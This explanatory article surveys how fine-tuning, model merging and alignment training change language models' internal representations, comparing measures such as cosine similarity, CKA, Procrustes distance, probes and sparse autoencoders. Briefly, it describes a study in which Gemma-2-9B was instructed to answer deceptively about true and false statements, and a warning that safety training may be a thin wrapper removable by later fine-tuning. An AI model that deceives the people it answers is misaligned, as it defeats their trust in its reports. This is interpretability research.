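# How fine-tuning, model merging and alignment training change the internal representations of foundation models

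## Hidden representations and how they are compared before and after training

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Most of the models discussed here are language models. They first learn to predict the next piece of a text, in a stage called pretraining that produces the base model. A base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on example answers, human preferences or a specialist task. Users of openly released models often fine-tune them further or combine several into one.

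Fine-tuning, model merging and alignment training change a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes every input. They therefore also change its hidden representations, the vectors it computes from each input on the way to an output. Outputs alone don't show which of these vectors changed, at what depth in the network, or whether the information they encoded survives. For example, a model that stops stating a fact after safety training may have lost the fact, or may still encode it without stating it.

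### From token to vector

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each in a table learned in pretraining. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, each vector has 1,152 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (26 in this model). In each layer, an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, transforms the vector at each position separately.

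Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of interpretability research. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector after layer l is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ), where h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁).

The vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank", and the layers then make the two vectors different. After the last layer L, an output head turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form, logits = W·h_L + b, where h_L is the vector after layer L, W is the "unembedding" matrix and b is a constant vector. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the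 model predicts are most likely to come next.

Because each layer adds its output to the same vector, a before-and-after comparison can show changed representations at a layer whose weights did not change. For example, if fine-tuning alters what layer 5 adds, the vector carries that change forward, and it can appear at layer 20.

### What later training does to the weights

Post-training is all training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts x with desired responses y and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable, by minimising the sum of −log p(y | x) over the examples. Preference training uses comparisons between responses instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's choices between responses to train a second model to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses that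 score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) lets such training use fewer computing resources by training far fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns an addition BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. Model merging, in its simplest form, involves no further training. It averages the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same base, or combines them by a similar rule.

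Researchers disagree about how deeply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model's representations. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes as the dominant view that SFT mainly draws out and restyles what the model learned in pretraining. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) offers evidence that the features inside vectors can change greatly even when the vectors look almost unchanged. The disagreement is partly about measurement, since the two sides rely on different methods.

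### Three measures of change

To compare two models, researchers feed both the same inputs and record the hidden vectors at the same layer. This gives two tables, X for the model before training and Y for the model after it. Each column is one coordinate of the vectors, but studies differ in what a row is. Chopra compares the models token by token and averages the results. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) first averages all the token vectors of an input into one, while *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the last token. Averaging over 200 tokens can hide a large change in two of them, so figures obtained in different ways are not directly comparable.

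**Cosine similarity** compares a vector x with its counterpart y by the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores their lengths. When the vectors come from different models, it also assumes that the models' coordinates correspond, which is a reasonable starting assumption for a model and its fine-tuned descendant but a poor one for two models trained separately.

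**Linear CKA**, or centered kernel alignment, avoids that assumption. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed to measure how similar each pair of inputs is within one model, do the same within the other, and compare the two patterns. If one model places two questions about France close together and far from a recipe, does the other do so too? After subtracting each column's mean, the score is

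CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it ignores rotation, reflection, overall scale and any shift that moves all the vectors together. Because the last of these can matter, Zhao and colleagues report the distance between the two models' average vectors as a separate quantity. Kornblith and colleagues also showed that CKA weights each direction by the amount of variance along it, so a few directions in which the data vary strongly can dominate the score.

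**Procrustes distance** lays one cloud of points over the other as closely as rotation and reflection allow, and measures the gap that remains:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all rotations and reflections Q.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) first centres the columns, which removes any common shift. The plain distance still depends on overall scale (*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, 2023), so Billa rescales both tables to unit size. The distance then runs from 0, for tables identical up to rotation, to √2, for tables with no linear relation. The best Q can be found exactly, and for tables of unit size the squared distance is 2 − 2s, where s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY.

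Williams and colleagues note that Procrustes distance has the further advantage of obeying the triangle inequality, so two models that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. CKA does not guarantee this. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) also proves that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations constrains how much decoding from the two differs on average, though this average can stay small even when one particular property can no longer be decoded.

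Kornblith and colleagues argue for ignoring rotation when comparing representations, because the orientation of a network's internal axes is largely an accident of training. Barez and colleagues add that no operation on a transformer's running vector singles out individual axes, so rotating them preserves the computation if the surrounding weights rotate to match. The case for ignoring rotation is less clear when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, because both start from the same axes and any rotation between them comes from fine-tuning. Such a rotation may leave the model's behaviour intact but still break tools built on the old coordinates.

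Cosine similarity can stay high even when fine-tuning reverses a coordinate that a later layer uses. Suppose fine-tuning changes the vector (10, 1) to (10, −1). The dot product is 100 − 1 = 99 and both vectors have length √101, so the cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. It is this high because the first coordinate is much larger than the second and has not changed. But the second coordinate has changed sign, and if a later layer uses that sign to determine the answer to a yes-or-no question, the answer flips.

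Now take four inputs, two with the vector (10, 1) and two with (10, −1), and change them in different ways:

| What training does to the four vectors | Average cosine similarity | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance, unit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns all of them by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reverses the second coordinate of all four | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |
| Reverses it for one input of each kind | 0.99 | 0 | √2 |

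Rotation reduces cosine similarity to 0, while CKA and Procrustes distance show no change. They also show no change when the second coordinate's sign is reversed for every input, because this is a reflection and the same inputs remain grouped together. In the last row, the grouping has broken up. Subtracting the mean removes the constant 10 and leaves only the second coordinate, whose new values are uncorrelated with the old ones. CKA and Procrustes distance therefore show the largest possible change, but cosine similarity is 0.99. A high average cosine similarity is thus weak evidence that content has survived, unless a large common component in the vectors has been ruled out.

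### How far CKA can be trusted

CKA has become the usual choice for comparisons of this kind, and its best-known critique is that of Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023. They took a set of representations, copied it, and moved part of the copy a distance c in one direction. As c grows, they proved, the linear CKA between original and copy approaches

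ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the unmoved points' mean / mean squared length of all points) × √D,

where ρ is the share of points left in place, up to one half, and D is the effective number of dimensions that the data occupy. The theorem also covers a single displaced point among thousands. Since ρ/(1 − ρ) is then roughly one over the number of points, one extreme outlier can pull the score close to zero although nothing else has moved.

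Such a shift need not affect what the network does. Davari and colleagues took a trained classifier's last-layer representations of 10,000 images and moved a subset in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA between the original and modified sets quickly fell to about 0, while the same linear classifier still classified both with more than 90% accuracy. They then retrained a network to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers, with a penalty for changing its original outputs. Accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% when all the layers were made to look alike, and 85.4% when they were made to look as different as possible. Accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7% when the grid of scores was made to show a Christmas tree or a sword. In one manipulated network they inspected, the optimisation had pushed part of a single class far away from the rest, as the theorem describes.

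These experiments used image classifiers, and the most striking one optimised for the distortion, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter the problematic shifts, and they recommend using several measures side by side. Billa used both CKA and Procrustes distance on 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs, with models of 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The two measures agreed every time on whether change grew or shrank towards the output, though they can still differ on the size of a change.

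CKA can also fail in the opposite way. It gives little weight to weak directions of variation, so it can miss the loss of useful information they carry. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested this on the last layer of BERT, an early language model, by deleting directions one at a time, starting with the weakest. The CKA distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts only after 97% of the directions were deleted. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the vectors to predict a sentence's sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance exceeded its own baseline between the two copies earlier, at about 85% of directions deleted and 70% accuracy.

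CKA can be misleadingly high when there are far fewer inputs than dimensions. Tang and colleagues computed CKA between two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with 200 rows (inputs) and 8,192 columns (dimensions), and obtained 0.976. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so in both tables each input resembles only itself, and the formula counts this as agreement. A corrected estimator that leaves out the self-comparisons gave 0.001. Studies of large language models often have more dimensions than inputs, so their scores can depend heavily on whether they applied the correction.

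Even a corrected CKA score needs a baseline, because models that share no training run can score close to 0.8, which could be mistaken for near-identity. Tang and colleagues compared models using the last token of 200 questions at layer 18. Corrected CKA averaged 0.801 between base models and their own instruction-tuned versions, and 0.646 between models from different families. One small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored higher against an unrelated model (0.685) than against its own tuned version (0.674).

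Some researchers now trim the data before computing CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), citing Davari and colleagues, removes the five coordinates with the highest variance so that a few extreme coordinates do not dominate the result. This makes CKA more sensitive to the remaining coordinates, but it can no longer detect changes in the ones removed.

### Reading what a vector encodes

Similarity measures quantify how much a representation changes, but not what the change means. To interpret the change, researchers use tools that decode information from a vector or intervene on it.

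A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on hidden vectors to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true or which country a sentence is about. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings, one of which is that a probe can score well by memorising individual words. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they assign random labels to word types and see how well the same kind of probe learns them (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). A probe that fits random labels nearly as well as real ones shows little about the model.

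Studies that compare a model before and after fine-tuning can either reuse the probe trained on the original model or train a new one. Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained at one stage of training works less well at another, because the axes of the representation may have moved. If the old probe fails and a new one succeeds, the information is still present in a different form. If both fail, the information may be gone, or a simple probe may no longer detect it.

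The logit lens feeds the vector from a middle layer straight into the output head, skipping the remaining layers, and needs no training. Given "The capital of France is", it may show at which layer "Paris" becomes the leading candidate, and running it on the model before and after training can show where the predictions start to differ. Readings from middle layers can be poor because the output head fits the final layer and, as Barez and colleagues explain, intermediate layers organise information differently. A middle layer may therefore contain the answer even if the logit lens doesn't show it. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer.

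Activation patching changes a hidden vector while a model is running to test whether the output depends on it. For example, a researcher asks a model for the capital of France and then for the capital of Italy, copies one hidden vector from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. If it does, the vector at that layer and position carries information that the answer depends on. The vector can also come from another model, such as the base model, as long as the two models' hidden vectors have the same number of dimensions and roughly the same axes.

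Single coordinates of a hidden vector usually respond to many unrelated things, and a common explanation is that models pack more features into a layer than it has coordinates. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary with many more directions than the vector has coordinates, and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of these directions. In the basic form that Chopra gives, the SAE computes the strength of each feature as c = ReLU(Mx + b), which sets negative values to zero, and rebuilds the vector x as Mᵀc. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Gemma 3 1B has 1,152 coordinates per hidden vector, and the largest dictionary that Chopra uses for it has 262,144 features. Labels for the features come from the texts that activate them.

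SAEs can expose changes like the one in the (10, 1) example because they give a faint direction its own feature. However, according to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of an SAE's features recur when researchers retrain it from a different random start, though broad groups of features are more stable. An SAE fitted to one version of a model also works less well on another, so when SAE features diverge after fine-tuning, part of the divergence can come from the SAE's poorer fit.

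### What a probe can decode and what the model uses

A successful probe shows that a vector contains certain information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model does, a researcher has to change the vector and measure the effect on the output, for example by removing the direction the probe found and checking whether the model's performance drops.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False". A linear probe predicted whether each statement was true from the model's vectors at layer 20. They ranked sparse autoencoder (SAE) features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

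Tiwari and colleagues then deleted features and counted how many answers changed. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Deleting features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6% of answers, although it strongly shifted the probe's reading. Deleting random features changed 1%. The evidence comes from one model, one layer and one task. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, but the order of the three groups stayed the same.

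*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but patching those vectors did not change the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. After fine-tuning, a probe can therefore remain just as accurate even if the model has stopped using the information it reads, and a drop in probe accuracy does not show that the vectors have stopped affecting the output.

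## The view that fine-tuning adds a thin layer to what pretraining built

Many researchers think that fine-tuning preserves most of what a model learned in pretraining and only adjusts how the model uses it. They make at least three claims, and evidence for one does not always support the others. One claim concerns circuits, sets of components that together carry out a task. These components are often attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module.

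| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A prompt or a few examples can bring out of the base model nearly everything the tuned model can do | Abilities that keep improving with more training and that no prompt or small dataset brings out |
| Circuit-level | The tuned model solves a task with the base model's circuit, and each part keeps its role | A tuned model that still performs well with the old circuit disabled, or whose components have taken on new roles |
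| Geometric | Hidden vectors keep roughly the arrangement they had before | Similarity no higher than between unrelated models, or the loss of distinctions that the base model's vectors encoded |

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known form of the view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA*. It holds that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches the model which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. They fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no preference training. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models, and rated its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's, then the state of the art, in 43%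 of cases. It also beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared Llama-2-7b-chat with its base model token by token. They had the tuned model answer 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed most often expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Words that carried the facts of an answer mostly stayed the same.

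These percentages overstate the similarity of the two models' answers. The base model was always continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun, and that text narrowed the range of likely next tokens. A few tokens can also change the rest of an answer. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and if one of them is "cannot", the answer may become a refusal.

Lin and colleagues provide more direct evidence with URIAL, a prompt containing instructions and three example answers. With this prompt, strong base models matched or outscored some tuned models on a test of 1,000 instructions. Since a prompt changes no weights, the base models must already have had the ability to write those answers.

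In a later paper, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of examples. In the Llama-3 models they analysed, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as they added more. They also compared two versions of Llama-3 8B, one trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples and one on 1,000 maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the LIMA model scored 14.7% and the maths model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers with the LIMA prompt, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24% of the time. Preference ratings like those behind the original hypothesis can therefore reflect style and miss a large difference in ability.

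Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the hypothesis needs a target level of performance. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach that performance:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P, with access to θ, on T ≥ δ }.

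On this definition, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. No one can compute the exact minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs made of compressed prompts, training examples or LoRA weights. Without these programs, the three base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised one of them, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3, to 72.2%. The best results could take far longer programs, and the base model SmolLM3 3B kept improving on GSM8K until programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, although the post-training data had included GSM8K's training problems.

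Short programs and small datasets show that a behaviour is easy to bring out, but not that the hidden vectors stay the same. Some of the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested contain a few compressed examples and the code to fine-tune the model on them. The length of such a program depends mostly on the examples, and would be the same however far training on them moved the model's hidden vectors. Zhou and colleagues examined what their model wrote, not its hidden vectors.

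*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the vectors. It defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain from changes to its output head alone, which leave every hidden vector unchanged. These changes made the base model safer and less toxic, but it still did worse than the tuned model on maths problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On those tasks, at least part of the gain from tuning seems to depend on changes deeper in the network. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that a base model can already contain knowledge that a new output head can't read. That is a fair objection to the definition of "superficial", but explaining the remaining gap still requires some change before the output head.

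### Wrappers over existing abilities

Evidence for the circuit-level claim comes from studies that intervene on a network's components. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small models whose abilities they could specify in advance. In their main experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count occurrences of a given letter in a string, mostly practicing on the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b. In the clearest case, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one. The tuned model computes g(f(x)), where f is the pretrained ability to count a's and g, which they call a "wrapper", adds one.

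After this fine-tuning the model did badly at counting a's, as if it had lost the ability. Three tests suggested that it had not:

- **Pruning.** They searched for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of a's. Removing just 5 to 15 of them restored much of the old ability and made the model worse at its new task.
- **Probing.** A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the model's hidden vectors.
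- **Reverse fine-tuning.** They trained the model to count a's again, and it reached perfect accuracy in about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had first learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and the higher of two learning rates. When the original model had practised more on b in pretraining, it recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps.

The pruning result is the strongest evidence of the three. If removing a handful of neurons restores an ability, most of the mechanism for it must still be present. The probe shows only that the count can be decoded, and relearning in 3,000 steps instead of 4,500 is a modest reduction.

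Jain and colleagues then repeated the probing and reverse fine-tuning on models that write short English stories. One fine-tuning method reduced the share of stories with a plot twist to 12%. Training the model to write twists again raised the share to 56% after 30 steps. A control model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps. Jain and colleagues warn that if safety training is a wrapper too, developers could remove it by accident when they fine-tune a model for an unrelated purpose.

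The wrapper result depends on gentle fine-tuning, with learning rates a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At the higher of these rates, the probe became less accurate in models that had little prior training on b. The main experiment also gave the model an easy shortcut, and a task without one may force larger changes.

### An old circuit that works better

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested the circuit-level claim in a full-sized language model, Llama-7B. The model had to keep track of objects in seven boxes. For example, after a list beginning "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", it had to complete "Box F contains the". They compared the base model with three fine-tuned versions, one trained on user conversations and two on arithmetic. Arithmetic training raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%,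 although it was unrelated to that task.

They first searched the base model for the attention heads that the answer depended on, by replacing signals between heads with signals from a scrambled version of the task. They found a circuit of 72 heads in four groups. Some heads determine the position of the right object in the text, others pass that position on, and a last group uses it to retrieve the object. The circuit alone matched the base model's full accuracy when they replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages.

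They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, base model's circuit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored close to zero. In the arithmetic models, the old circuit alone did better than the whole base model, so the same heads had improved. Patching experiments indicated that each group of heads still performed the same function.

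Prakash and colleagues looked for the source of the improvement by copying the outputs of selected heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B while both processed the same input. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The base model could use the fine-tuned model's vectors without any translation, which suggests that the two models' representations are compatible. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning "enhances, rather than fundamentally alters, the mechanistic operation of the model".

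How thin the added layer is depends on what one counts. A fresh search in the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, more than double the original 72. These circuits included nearly all of the original heads, and the additional heads did the same kinds of work. But the search covered only attention heads and treated every MLP as part of the computation, so it could not show whether the MLPs had changed. The findings also concern only one task. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who followed circuits through fine-tuning on maths tasks and found that it mainly reorganised the connections between components, rather than simply adding or removing components.

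### Reasoning training as elicitation

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are harder for this view to explain because training improves them so much. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that some of this training mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it could already perform.

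Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features on a reasoning model's hidden vectors, averaged over each sentence of its reasoning. The features corresponded to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each kind, the researchers learned a vector that steers the base model towards that step when added to its hidden vectors. They then built a hybrid in which the base model generates the text with its weights unchanged. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the hybrid uses the reasoning model's hidden vector to choose a kind of step and adds the matching vector.

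The results depended on how the reasoning model had been trained. For four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models, averaged over three maths tests, while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In the largest pair, at 32 billion parameters, the base model scored 69.5% on GSM8K, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. For four other models, trained by SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, the hybrid closed only about 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly organises existing abilities, while imitating another model's reasoning can add new ones.

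In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, picking the kind of step at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, so the choice of step matters. But the base model in the hybrid gets help from the reasoning model, which runs alongside it throughout and whose next tokens were used to train the added vectors. On the two harder maths tests, the 32-billion-parameter hybrid closed only 49% and 60% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for the imitation-trained models could also mean that the method failed to find the right vectors.

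Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, had earlier studied backtracking, in which a model breaks off ("Wait...") and tries another approach. They used the DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the imitation-trained models for which the hybrid gained essentially nothing. They ran this reasoning model's texts through the base model, averaged the base model's layer-10 vectors from shortly before each backtrack, and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's vectors made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's had no such effect. The direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with one computed from the reasoning model's own vectors.

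This result supports the geometric claim but not the simplest form of the circuit-level one. The base model already had the direction, and fine-tuning largely preserved it while adding a way of turning it into backtracking. Ward and colleagues describe the direction as "repurposed". They also found it active in many contexts where no backtracking followed, so it is probably only one part of the mechanism.

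### How far the geometry stays the same

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) fine-tuned BERT for labelling tasks, such as marking each word's part of speech, and examined how its hidden vectors were arranged before and after. The vectors for each label formed a cluster. They measured the distance between every pair of clusters and correlated the distances before fine-tuning with those after it. On four tasks the correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers, which changed most. Labels that had been far apart tended to remain so, and they conclude that fine-tuning does not change the higher layers arbitrarily.

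With a correlation of 0.5, the old distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones, so a lot could still have changed. The measure also doesn't detect uniform spreading of the clusters or changes inside them.

Newer models score higher on a different measure. In OLMo2-32B, Zhao and colleagues found a CKA between the base and SFT models of above 0.98 in most layers and about 0.94 in the last. These scores may be too high, because they used only 1,000 inputs for representations with thousands of dimensions and did not apply the small-sample correction. Chopra's SAE results are another reason for caution.

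Zhou and Srikumar also found that fine-tuning BERT to label parts of speech made a distinction it had learned in pretraining harder to read from its vectors. Part-of-speech labelling puts all prepositions under one label, while another of their tasks requires telling prepositions apart by function. After fine-tuning, the gaps around all 40 function labels shrank. A new classifier identified the functions with 83.24% accuracy, down from 87.75% before fine-tuning. Because this classifier was trained on the fine-tuned vectors, the drop cannot be due to using a classifier fitted to the old ones.

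## The view that fine-tuning rewrites features which coarse measures miss

High similarity scores are the main geometric evidence that fine-tuning changes little. Some researchers argue that these scores are too coarse, because training could switch many weaker features on or off without turning a vector far, much as in the (10, 1) example. They instead examine individual features, the difference between two models' vectors, or the structure of the weight change. They find more change than cosine similarity or CKA shows, though some of it is an artifact of the finer tools.

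### Similar vectors, different features

Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions, separately on four tasks. Three tasks used 2,000 examples each: MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), GSM8K (maths problems) and WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests). The fourth used 50 examples of tool calling, in which a model writes structured commands for other software.

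Chopra then ran each tuned model on held-out examples from its own task and compared its vectors with the starting model's at layers 7, 13 and 22. Chopra also passed both sets of vectors through SAEs trained on the starting model and compared the resulting lists of feature strengths. The table gives the cosine similarities at the end of training, using the largest SAE dictionary.

| Task | Vectors: layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 | SAE features: layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
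|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

The similarity of the SAE features also fell faster than that of the layer-22 vectors they came from. Between the 400th and the 2,000th MultiNLI example, feature similarity fell from 0.740 to 0.557, while vector similarity fell from 0.971 to 0.960.

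A cosine similarity of 0.960 reflects a larger change than it might seem to. If a vector keeps its length, it moves by √(2 − 2 × 0.96) times its length, or about 28%. At 0.996, it moves by about 9%. The raw vectors at layer 22 had therefore moved a fair distance too.

To find out which features changed, Chopra computed the main directions along which the tuned model's vectors differed from the starting model's, nudged the starting model's vectors along each direction at 500 tokens, and counted the features that switched on or off. For directions that flipped unusually many features, Chopra had a language model sort the ten most frequently flipped features by topic. Many had no obvious link to the task. Features for computer code made up 40% of the list at layer 22 after MultiNLI training and 25% after GSM8K training, and half of the layer-7 list for GSM8K was unrelated trivia. Chopra concludes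 that fine-tuning is not fully "surgical".

These percentages come from very few features (4 out of 10, 5 out of 20 and 5 out of 10). Chopra also does not report a base rate for how often code features flip when the nudge is in a random direction. For tool calling at layer 22, the share of unrelated features varied with dictionary size, from 42.5% with the smallest dictionary to 12% with the largest. A small dictionary has to merge several concepts into one feature, so some features that look unrelated may partly encode something relevant.

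Chopra also claims that safety training, unlike the other tasks, acts mostly on early layers, citing 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But Chopra lists ten features for every direction selected, so these counts show only that the method selected three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

The three directions could be a by-product of the selection rule, which picks directions whose flip count is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or the top five if none qualifies. Chopra stops adding directions once they cover 90% of the variance, and at layer 7 a single direction covered 89.29%. If this left only three directions to compare, none could exceed the cutoff, and the fallback would select all three.

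The direct measures in the table do not support the claim. Safety training changed layer 22 far more than layer 7. Of the three tasks with 2,000 examples, safety training changed layer 7 the least.

### How much of the drop comes from thresholds

An SAE feature stays off until its input score crosses a threshold, and in Chopra's SAEs its strength then equals the score. With a threshold of 5, a drop in the score from 5.1 to 4.9 reduces the feature's strength from 5.1 to 0. Few features are active at once, so a few such changes can matter. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports about 11 active features per token for one of Google's SAEs for Gemma 3 1B. If 11 equally strong features are active and 5 are replaced by others of the same strength, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is 6/11, or 0.55, close to the lowest figure in Chopra's table.

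Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured this effect in small Pythia language models. The SAEs in the main tests keep only the 16 or 32 highest-scoring features at each token and set the rest to zero. Li removed one feature at one layer and recorded which features were active at the next. The active set changed in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the set accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in feature strengths. In an SAE whose strengths rise smoothly from zero, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%.

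Li also converted the features back into the model's own vectors and found that the features entering and leaving the set implied a larger change than the model had undergone. Chopra's SAEs have the same kind of jump, so their figures probably exaggerate the change too.

However, thresholds may not explain the whole drop. In Li's SAEs, the cutoff was 6% to 15% of the highest score at the same token, so a feature that barely crosses it is weak. Suppose 16 features are active, one at full strength and 15 at 15% of that strength. Replacing all 15 weak features would still leave a cosine similarity of about 0.75. If the proportions are similar in Gemma's SAEs, a fall to 0.557 also requires changes in strong features.

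A more direct test would shift the starting model's vectors in random directions, as far as fine-tuning moved them, and measure how much SAE similarity falls. Chopra reports no such control. Without it, the result shows that the active features changed, but not that fine-tuning changed them more than any other disturbance of equal size would.

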